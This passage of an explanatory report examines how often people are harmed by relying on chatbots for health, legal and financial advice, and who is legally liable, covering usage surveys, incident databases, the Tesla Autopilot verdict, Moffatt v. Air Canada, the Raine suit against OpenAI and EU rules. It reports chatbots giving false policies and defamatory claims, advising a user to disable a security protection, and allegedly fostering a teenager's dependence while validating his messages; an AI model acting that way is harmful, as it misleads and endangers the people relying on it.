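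Despite this ruling, people may still be able to keep some chats about a lawsuit from the other side. In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in a lawsuit over her employment, hand over material about her use of ChatGPT (*Warner v. Gilbarco*). He treated the material as her own preparation for the case and held that typing it into ChatGPT didn't give up the protection, because ChatGPT is a tool and not an opponent. One important difference is that Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner had lawyers who could have directed him, but the judges also disagreed about what it means to give information to an AI company. Neither decision binds other courts, and Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality may not apply to a business account with stricter terms.

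Rakoff also wrote that even if Heppner had typed privileged information from his lawyers into Claude, he would have given up the privilege by sharing it. On this reasoning, a client who uploads a lawyer's letter to a chatbot to check the advice, as Graciela Dela Torre did, could lose the right to keep that advice from the other side.

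## How often does unsafe use cause harm?

There is no reliable figure for how often unsafe use harms people. The cases of the man who ate sodium bromide and the photographer who lost his drive show that it happens, but not whether it happens to one user in a thousand or one in a hundred million.

### What a rate needs

To calculate a rate of harm, you need to count both the harms and the uses that could have caused them. If 50 people come to harm after 10 million questions about medication, the rate is 5 per million questions. To judge whether chatbots make people less safe, you also need to know how many would have come to harm if they had instead used a search engine, asked a relative or done nothing.

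The number of uses, the number of harms and the comparison with not using a chatbot are all hard to measure. One person may send ten messages about a single headache, so it is unclear whether to count messages, conversations or decisions. A harm is counted only if somebody notices it, connects it to the chatbot and judges that a reasonable precaution would have prevented it. Nobody can observe the same person both asking a chatbot and not asking one, so a fair comparison usually requires randomly assigned groups.

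The Oxford trial had a count of uses and a control group, but its patients were fictional, so none of them could be harmed. The trial in Kenyan clinics had real patients, a count of failed treatments and a comparison group, but the model's users were trained clinicians, who are in a very different position from someone alone at home with a phone.

### How many people ask about health, law and money

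Of the three, the number of uses is the best known. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, or about 200 million people. The company's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* gave a figure of over 230 million for the broader category of "health and wellness". By July 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than 300 million people a week, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. These figures are probably roughly right because OpenAI has the logs, but the company decides what counts as a health question and has a commercial interest in the subject.

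Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, an independent source, found a similar pattern. It analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026 that 65,689 American adults had agreed to share. Health was the most common of 28 subjects, at 10.2% of conversations. The share rose to 22% when emotional support and conversations only partly about health were included.

Another 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law, and 53% of those were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. That is about 4% of all conversations, or roughly 140,000 in the panel. People who volunteer a year of their chats may not be typical, and those with the most sensitive problems may be the least willing to volunteer.

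Results from polls of the general public vary widely depending on the question. KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* summarises polls that Pew and KFF, two American research organisations, published in June 2026. The table compares these polls with OpenAI's survey.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used AI tools for health or healthcare in the past three months | About 60% of US adults |
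| KFF | Use AI at least monthly for health information and advice | 29% of Americans |
| Pew | Have used a chatbot for medical advice | 20% of chatbot users |

About half of American adults had used a chatbot, so Pew's figure comes to roughly a tenth of all adults. Much of the difference between survey estimates probably comes from wording. "Health" can include a question about calories, while "medical advice" sounds like something a doctor gives. Some people may also count the AI summary above their search results as an AI tool.

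Whether use is unsafe depends on what people do with the answer. In the Pew report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Yam (2026) reports that some people use chatbots to diagnose themselves, while others want to understand lab results. Nearly all of them find the information helpful. This is weak evidence that the information was accurate, because lay readers in experiments also approved of most of the inaccurate medical answers they read.

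It is even harder to count the people who act on an answer without consulting a professional. Researchers can ask in a survey whether someone saw a doctor afterwards, but a "no" doesn't show whether the person needed one, since they could have had a blister or a blood clot. Chat logs omit any checking that users do elsewhere and don't mention. In political conversations, people in the Rutgers panel asked ChatGPT to back up what it had told them only 0.22% of the time and mentioned a source of their own 0.36% of the time. They may have checked far more often in another browser tab or by phoning somebody.

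### What incident records contain

The AI Incident Database has the most convenient totals for harm. As of July 2026, an automated classification based on the MIT risk repository had labelled 560 of its incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. Those 988 incidents are only part of the collection, because the database numbers its incidents and the wiped drive in Greece was number 1,433.

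The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls an incident "unintentional" if its outcome was unexpected, even if no user did anything careless. The category therefore covers a hiring system that turns out to reject women, or a driverless car that hits a cyclist, so 560 is not a count of accidents caused by unsafe use. Discrimination and toxic content alone account for 219 of the 988 incidents.

The classification by subject has the opposite problem. Five of the seven broad subjects cover 948 of the 988 incidents. If each incident has exactly one subject, only 40 are left for the other two, which are "human-computer interaction" (which includes "Overreliance and unsafe use") and social and environmental harm. But an incident in which someone acted on a false answer could easily be classified under false information (105 incidents) or unreliable systems (253). Unsafe use would make up about 40% of all incidents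 if those 358 counted along with the 40, and at most about 4% if none of the 358 did.

The totals also depend heavily on who looks for incidents. One researcher's list of court decisions about invented citations and similar errors has more than twice as many entries as this entire classification, which covers incidents of every kind. Legal errors are easier to find, so the larger count doesn't mean that AI use is more dangerous in law than in medicine.

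### What users report themselves

A different team from the one that coded the 499 incidents looked for complaints. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to June 2025. A language model sorted the problems people described into seven categories from a US government framework for AI risk. It chose the same category as human coders in 87% of a test sample.

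Problems with validity and reliability, such as false or inconsistent answers, made up 61.3% of reports on average. Safety problems made up 6.39% and privacy problems 3.85%. The safety problems included emotional dependence and dangerous advice. In one case, ChatGPT suggested that a user turn off a browser protection across a whole website, without explaining that this would create a serious security hole.

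These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often conversations go wrong. If a chatbot starts crashing every afternoon, its users will complain about the crashes, and the share of complaints about safety will fall even though the advice is no safer.

Many of the complaints also describe annoyance rather than harm, and some "safety" reports came from users who liked that a model would write gory scenes. More seriously, people can only report problems they notice. The user who described the browser protection understood why the advice was bad, but someone who didn't would have followed it and reported nothing.

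### How a tiny rate can produce many cases

Suppose 200 million people each ask one health question a week. The other numbers in this example are hypothetical. If 2% of the answers contain a serious error, 4 million people receive one. If a tenth of them, or 400,000 people, act on it without checking, and one in a thousand of those is seriously injured, there are 400 serious injuries a week, or about 20,800 a year.

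The rate is two injuries per million questions. Someone who asked one question a week for a year would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury, which many people would accept for a useful service. So the risk to each user could be tiny even if thousands of people are hurt every year.

The estimate would fall to about 15 injuries a week if each of the three hypothetical rates were a third as high, and rise to 10,800 if each were three times as high. Nobody has measured these rates in ordinary use well enough to rule out either end of that range. The last rate, the chance that acting on a wrong answer injures someone, is the least certain.

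The effect of chatbots also depends on what people would otherwise have used. If the same 200 million people had used a search engine and suffered three injuries per million questions, there would have been 600 injuries a week, so the chatbot prevents 200. If searching had led to one injury per million, the chatbot adds 200. In both cases, 400 people a week can truthfully report that a chatbot hurt them.

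Harm this rare would be hard to detect in a randomised trial. If 10,000 people each asked one question a week for a year, researchers would expect about one serious injury in total. Trials are therefore much better at measuring more common outcomes, such as whether people choose the right level of care, and researchers have to estimate injuries from those results.

### What experts believe

Researchers sometimes ask experts to estimate harm that nobody can count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's responses and reasons. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025.

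For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm that might occur over the next five years. The levels ranged from "negligible" to "catastrophic" (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses). They rated only the risks they knew about, and 111 of them claimed expertise in "overreliance and unsafe use".

This risk came 20th out of 24 for severity, well below cyberattacks and weapons. But when all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, it came eighth. The study suggests that some risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that the severity scale didn't cover part of what worried people. The second explanation seems plausible here because the category includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the scale's ten kinds of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy,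 obviously covers loneliness.

The severity scale measures total harm across the world, not harm per use, so a low ranking also doesn't mean that accidents are rare. One expert pointed out that a single lawyer's brief with invented cases could easily cost $10,000, enough to pass the lowest of the five levels.

The probabilities of catastrophe are harder to take at face value. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if companies and governments take sensible, affordable precautions. The incident records show no harm close to that scale from overreliance and unsafe use, although they would miss most slow or hidden damage. The study describes its values as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". It also warns that its panel consists of specialists in AI risk, who may be unusually worried and often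 give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

Its findings about who is vulnerable don't depend on those probabilities. On a five-point scale, the experts typically rated the vulnerability of users and other people affected by AI at 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. They gave similarly high responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. "Responsibility" here combined who ought to act, who is able to and whose failure to act lets the harm happen, so it isn't the same as legal liability. Some experts disagreed, including one who, writing about discrimination, compared AI to a knife and argued that holding makers responsible for knife crime would only lead them to sell blunt knives.

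### Who is most exposed

"Users" is too broad a category to be very useful, because it includes both a programmer who asks for a film recommendation and a patient who asks about insulin.

People who have trouble getting professional help are the most plausible high-risk group. A March poll by KFF (2026) found that many people, especially younger adults, asked AI about their health because of the cost of care or difficulty getting it. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found slightly higher trust in AI health information among people without regular access to care. These people therefore have fewer ways to catch an error and may be slightly less inclined to look for one.

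Age also affects the risk, but it isn't clear which age group faces more danger. NORC found the biggest increases in use among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users. Older people tend to take more medicines, so a wrong answer about combining them can do more damage. But younger adults use chatbots more, and in KFF's June poll they were more confident that they could tell true health information from false.

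Some of the people at risk never use the chatbot themselves, and some, such as two-year-olds, can't question the dose they're given. Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week in October 2026 about healthcare for someone else, according to an OpenAI estimate in EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. In the Rutgers panel, mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers.

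These surveys are fairly good evidence of who relies on chatbots and who lacks a second opinion, but weak evidence of who gets hurt, because the surveys didn't measure injuries and the people with the fewest alternatives may also gain the most. OpenAI describes a woman in Indonesia who suddenly lost vision. Her family blamed tiredness, but her daughter in San Francisco described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother checked her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight.

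OpenAI chose that story, and a plaintiff's lawyer would choose a different one. Hospitals could collect less selective evidence by asking every emergency patient whether they had consulted a chatbot, what it advised and how long they waited before coming in. The hospitals would still miss people who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice, both those who were right to do so and those who died as a result.

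## Who is legally responsible when a user is harmed?

A court can decide who should pay for one injury without knowing how often chatbots hurt people. The company will often argue that the user should have checked, read the warning or followed the terms of use. This defense has limits because companies are legally expected to plan for some carelessness. Judges have applied this idea to cars and power tools for decades but have only begun to apply it to chatbots.

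### The basic rules

Most of the lawsuits so far are American, and the details of the law differ from state to state. The man who broke his wrist after mixing a herbal remedy with his heart tablet might start by claiming a design defect.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes two tests Florida courts use to decide whether a product is defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. The man could argue that the assistant should have asked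 about his dose or shown him the leaflet before it answered.

He could also claim a failure to warn. A maker has to warn of dangers that aren't obvious, and a proper warning describes what might happen, such as "Wrong answers about combining medicines can cause serious injury." The line "Check important information" is only an instruction, because it doesn't describe what might happen.

The company could respond that he misused the product. This defence works best against uses that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen. If the maker should have expected the mistake, the user's carelessness usually doesn't end the case, but it may reduce the payment. Under a rule called comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame. If the man's losses come to $100,000 and the jury puts 60% of the fault on him, he would get $40,000 in California, where people can recover something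 however large their share of the fault. In most states he would get nothing, because they bar recovery by anyone who bears more than half of the fault.

None of these rules requires a perfectly safe product. Florida's courts have repeatedly held that a manufacturer is not liable for every foreseeable accident involving its product.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The most developed example of a user trusting automation too much is a car crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. He had switched on Autopilot, which could steer within a lane and control the car's speed but needed the driver to watch the road. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on the phone trying to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked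 Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee had misused the system. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, and only with a fully attentive driver. McGee told the emergency operator he hadn't been looking, and later agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

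But Tesla had made this misuse easy, and had recorded it. Despite the manual, drivers could switch on Autopilot on a two-lane country road. If a driver ignored repeated alerts to pay attention, the car issued a "strikeout" and turned Autopilot off, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and then drive. McGee had collected 23 strikeouts in three months, one of them on the trip that ended in the crash. On that trip the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm about them and didn't brake.

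In June 2025, when deciding whether the case should go to a jury, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's argument that the driver, McGee, was the only real cause. An injury can have several legal causes as long as each contributed substantially. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent, and McGee had testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. He knew he was responsible for the car, but that didn't prove he knew how badly Autopilot might fail.

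Bloom's reasoning about warnings is the part most relevant to chatbots. Tesla said it had no duty to warn because everyone knows that drivers must watch the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision was obvious to people. The product's name and the company's publicity could have led people to think this was safe, and Tesla's own surveys had found that many consumers believed "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself.

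She treated the dashboard messages as closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not what could happen if they didn't. The manual mentioned injury and death, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, that would normally defeat a claim about inadequate warnings. The plaintiffs could continue because they argued that Tesla had made the manual hard to read by putting it on the car's touchscreen.

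A chatbot company could have the same problem if its only serious warning is deep in its terms of use, or if it advertises an assistant as a reliable expert and then says that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes.

#### The verdict

At the trial, the engineering professor Missy Cummings testified that Tesla had known before the crash that drivers were ignoring its alerts. She also testified that other carmakers already used location data to block such systems on unsuitable roads (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies*, 2025). In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

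The jury valued the losses at $129 million, made up of $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's one-third share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owed almost $243 million in total. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs separately.

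The $242 million verdict against Tesla depended heavily on who got hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that with the same split of fault, a driver suing for his own injuries would have received nothing in most states. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, the jury assigned Tesla no blame.

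Like McGee, most people who follow a chatbot's bad advice both make the mistake and suffer for it. A toddler whose father gives her the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice is in Angulo's position, because she did nothing wrong. Nobody can reduce her compensation by arguing that she was careless, although a jury could assign much of the fault to her father. The law may therefore give companies a stronger reason to protect bystanders than to protect their own customers.

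#### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wants the court to reverse the judgment. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and three other groups argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented such reckless driving. They say that the features the plaintiffs wanted, including location limits and cameras to watch the driver, were not standard then, and that Florida law requires products to be judged by the technology of their time. Some of the features also had drawbacks. A car that brakes for hazards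 outside its lane may brake for hazards that don't exist and be hit from behind. The groups warn that companies will add fewer safety features if juries punish them for adding one without adding every other.

The point about drawbacks is serious and also applies to chatbots, since an assistant that refuses every medical question would be safer in one way but useless in another. The point about 2019 technology is weaker, because a feature can be feasible before it becomes standard. The plaintiffs had evidence that Cadillac's competing system already would not work on unsuitable roads, and that US safety investigators had recommended such limits in 2017. One of the plaintiffs' experts also thought that a longer wait after each strikeout would have prevented the crash, which would presumably have needed only a software change.

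Causation looks like a more vulnerable part of the verdict. Drivers of ordinary cars also drop their phones, and some run the same stop sign. Cummings conceded before the trial that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone if he had not been using Autopilot.

The punitive damages are also in doubt. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve them. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the "net" compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The effect of that limit depends on whether "net" means the full compensation or only Tesla's share. Three times the full $129 million would be $387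 million, so the punitive award would fit under the limit, but three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would cut Tesla's total to roughly $170 million.

Even if the verdict survives, it won't show exactly what a company must do about careless users, because the jury also heard about Tesla's marketing and its handling of data from the crash, and either could have influenced the award. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist.

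### Does a customer have to check a chatbot's answer?

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated this policy.

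British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) under the law of negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't require a defective product. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that reasonable reliance on that information caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another isn't. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the overpayment, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

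Business Law Today notes that this wasn't a court decision, and the facts were unusually good for the customer. Air Canada sets its own fares, so a customer could hardly find a better authority on them. By contrast, a general chatbot's developer doesn't decide which medicines are safe together, and its product may display a reminder to check its answers. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave Rivers a copy, so he didn't have to decide whether suitable terms would have protected it.

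Warnings have helped a chatbot company in court at least once. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and he hadn't believed the claim. Nobody had acted on the false answer, so the ruling offers little guidance on cases where a user trusts a false answer and is harmed.

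### The Raine case

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT in a way that fostered dependence, because it remembered personal details, expressed empathy and kept validating what he wrote. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that the conversations continued.

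In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It pointed to its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited using the service for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The terms also told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. OpenAI added that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

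The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to behave.

These are competing claims, and an answer to a lawsuit only lists defences for a court to test. The family has to overcome the courts' traditional view that suicide is an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, although there are exceptions. But the alleged flags resemble McGee's strikeouts. If proved, they would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have foreseen how he was using the product, and the dispute would shift to what it should have done about it.

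### Can a use be both forbidden and foreseeable?

A company that bans a particular use has thought of it. Tesla's manual told drivers not to use the steering feature on city streets because Tesla expected some of them to try. Similarly, a term that prohibits using a chatbot for self-harm is evidence that the company foresaw that use. It is therefore hard for a company to argue both that the user broke its rules and that it could not have foreseen the misuse.

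OpenAI's lawyers may not have meant the two defences as one argument. Defendants can plead defences that contradict each other, and they may lose any defence they leave out, so lawyers tend to list them all.

The company can make a better argument by conceding that the use was foreseeable and claiming that it did enough about it by refusing dangerous requests, displaying crisis lines and telling people the limits of the product. The dispute is then about whether those precautions were reasonable, which seems like the right question. A sentence in the terms of use is only one of the precautions to be weighed.

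Asking a chatbot about symptoms is plainly foreseeable, and OpenAI would find it especially hard to claim otherwise. Its terms say that ChatGPT is not for treating health conditions, but the company also publishes estimates that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health. In a suit from July 2026, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His suit and the three over Nelson, Winters and Wan all raise the issue of foreseeability.

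How precisely the company had to foresee the harm also matters. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument has some force for malicious misuse, where another person's crime comes between the product and the injury. It has much less force for unsafe use, because a designer who knows that thousands of people will ask about combining medicines can foresee that some will faint without knowing which ones.

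A company isn't liable for an injury just because it could foresee it. Kitchen knife makers, for example, can foresee that some users will cut their fingers. The injured person must also identify a better design or warning and show that it would probably have prevented or reduced the injury.

Companies sometimes treat their terms of use as the user's agreement not to sue or to accept the risk. American courts generally don't let sellers of new products use contracts to escape liability for consumers' injuries. Minors can often cancel their contracts, and bystanders haven't agreed to the terms.

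### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Design-defect law covers products, and it isn't clear that text counts as a product. In 1991, a federal appeals court in California heard a case about two people who needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating mushrooms they had picked. The court held that product liability law didn't cover the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass.

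A chatbot is like a publisher in that it produces text on any subject, and like a product in that it is a machine people use to get a specific result. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind the Character.AI chatbots. The judge limited those claims to the design of the app, excluding the ideas and expressions in it.

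That distinction explains why plaintiffs focus so much on memory, flattery and missing safeguards. The man with the heart tablet would have a better argument if he said that the assistant should have asked about his other medicines, rather than that its sentence was false. The false sentence is the most obvious fault, but it may be the hardest to bring under product law. He could instead claim ordinary negligence or, as Moffatt did, negligent misrepresentation, but then he would have to show that the company was careless. A company that tested its model thoroughly might have acted reasonably and still released one that is sometimes wrong.

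### Suits by US states

State governments can avoid some of these problems by suing AI companies themselves. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states did in October, and California did in November. The states that sued in October allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, and that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). OpenAI has defended its protections for young users and said it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

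States usually bring such cases under consumer-protection laws, which prohibit deceptive claims. They generally have to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, but often don't have to prove that a statement injured a particular person, so a user's carelessness is mostly irrelevant. If a company advertises its chatbot as dependable on health questions but tells people in its terms not to depend on it, the contradiction could help the state rather than the company.

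General promises are hard to test, which weakens these suits. The claim "helpful for health questions" may be true of most answers but badly wrong about a few. A state would have a stronger case if it could show that the company's own tests contradicted its public claims. Another weakness is that any penalties may go to the state instead of the people who were hurt.

Florida is on both sides of the larger argument. The state sued OpenAI, and a month later its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the appeals court to throw out the Tesla verdict. He can defend both positions because the Tesla brief is largely about the size of punitive damages. But OpenAI could also make the brief's main argument, that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

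### Practising medicine or law without a licence

In its suit, Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, among other things. This kind of claim appeals to plaintiffs because the alleged wrong is giving the advice, so it matters less whether the user should have checked it.

Deciding what counts as practising law is difficult. Anyone may publish a book about eviction law, but telling a particular tenant what to file in her case is usually a lawyer's job. A chatbot moves from general information to individual advice as soon as the tenant describes her situation.

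In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, amounted to unauthorised legal practice. Within months the state legislature exempted such software, provided that it clearly and conspicuously stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The appeals court then cancelled the judge's ban on the program. Under that statute, a disclaimer protects the company from a claim that it practised law without a licence, but doesn't make the advice any more accurate.

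Several states have since passed narrower laws about health care:

| State | What the law does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental or behavioural health care | In force since July 2025 |
| Illinois | Bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it | In force since August 2025 |
| California | Bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice | In force since January 2026 |

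California's law clearly covers a general chatbot that claims to be a qualified therapist, but not one that gives bad advice without claiming a qualification. The Nevada and Illinois laws mainly target how companies present their services. It is less clear how they apply when someone uses an ordinary assistant as a therapist, because the company may never have offered therapy.

A broader New York proposal, Senate Bill 7263, would have made companies liable when a chatbot gives substantive advice that would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give, in fields including medicine and law. Companies could not have avoided liability just by telling users they were talking to a machine.

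A rule like that would directly address foreseeable reliance. It would also discourage companies from letting chatbots explain a lab result or an eviction notice to someone who can't afford a professional, even when the explanation is right. The California approach has a smaller downside, since nobody benefits from a chatbot that falsely claims to have a medical licence.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act gives providers three duties regarding reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning predictable use outside a system's intended purpose. They must assess and reduce the risks of such misuse, describe known risks in the instructions, and design the system so that human supervisors can prevent or limit the harm. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

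But all three duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for sorting emergency patients or screening job applicants. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider intends. A general-use chatbot whose provider says it isn't for medical decisions will usually stay outside the category, however many people ask it about their medicines. The definition of foreseeable misuse therefore has no effect on the products most likely to be misused. If another company adapts the same model to sort emergency patients, that company takes on the duties.

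Under a deal that EU negotiators reached in May 2026, the start date for most duties for high-risk AI moves from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Unlike the AI Act, the new Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation for harm caused by defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including software that a company supplies for free as part of its business. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.

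Under the European directive, a company can't exclude this liability in its terms of use, but courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. To help people who can't see inside a complex system, the directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. In some cases courts must also presume that the product was defective, for example if it didn't comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.

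It covers only certain losses, such as a broken wrist, medically recognised psychological harm, or the destruction of private data like 15 years of family photographs. It doesn't cover the loss of a photographer's work files. The traveller who missed her flight because of a wrong answer about visas lost only money, so she would need another legal basis for a claim. Exposure of the mother's hospital records wouldn't be enough by itself, although data-protection law might help her.

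Chatbots raise an old question about books, which is whether wrong information can make a product defective. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive likewise excludes information as such. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information, and an injured user could reply that software which generates false medical advice is itself defective. The user's argument seems stronger, because a chatbot produces the mistake itself while a newspaper only prints its columnist's, but no court has to accept it.

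| EU rule | Does it reach a general chatbot? |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties on foreseeable misuse | Usually not, unless the provider intends it for a high-risk purpose |
| AI Act duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Yes, since August 2026, unless this is obvious |
| AI Act duties on general-purpose models | Yes, through the underlying model, but these mostly concern documentation and, for the most powerful models, large-scale risks |
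| New Product Liability Directive | Probably, for injury and some other losses, although its application to wrong answers is unsettled |

Chatbots that went on sale before the new directive's starting date stay under the old rules, which date from 1985 and don't clearly cover software. Someone injured by a chatbot the week before that date would have to rely on those rules. But under the new directive, a substantially modified product can count as a new one, even if the modification is a software update. A company that replaces the model behind its chatbot in early 2027 may therefore bring the whole service under the new rules.

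## What makes use safer?

Legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but they still need methods that work. They can change what users read, what users have to do to get an answer, or how the model behaves. Most tests of these methods use quiz questions or invented patients, so they measure people's judgement rather than actual injuries.

Since a remedy can also put people off right answers, the most useful experiments count how often they accept each kind.

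### Warnings and disclaimers

A disclaimer is meant to remind people, just before they act on a chatbot's answer, that the answer could be wrong. Adding one costs a company almost nothing, yet disclaimers seem to have become rarer in medical answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model isn't a medical professional and can't replace one. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. Across all years, only 2.5% of answers to questions about medicines and their interactions, like the one about the sleeping remedy, included a disclaimer.

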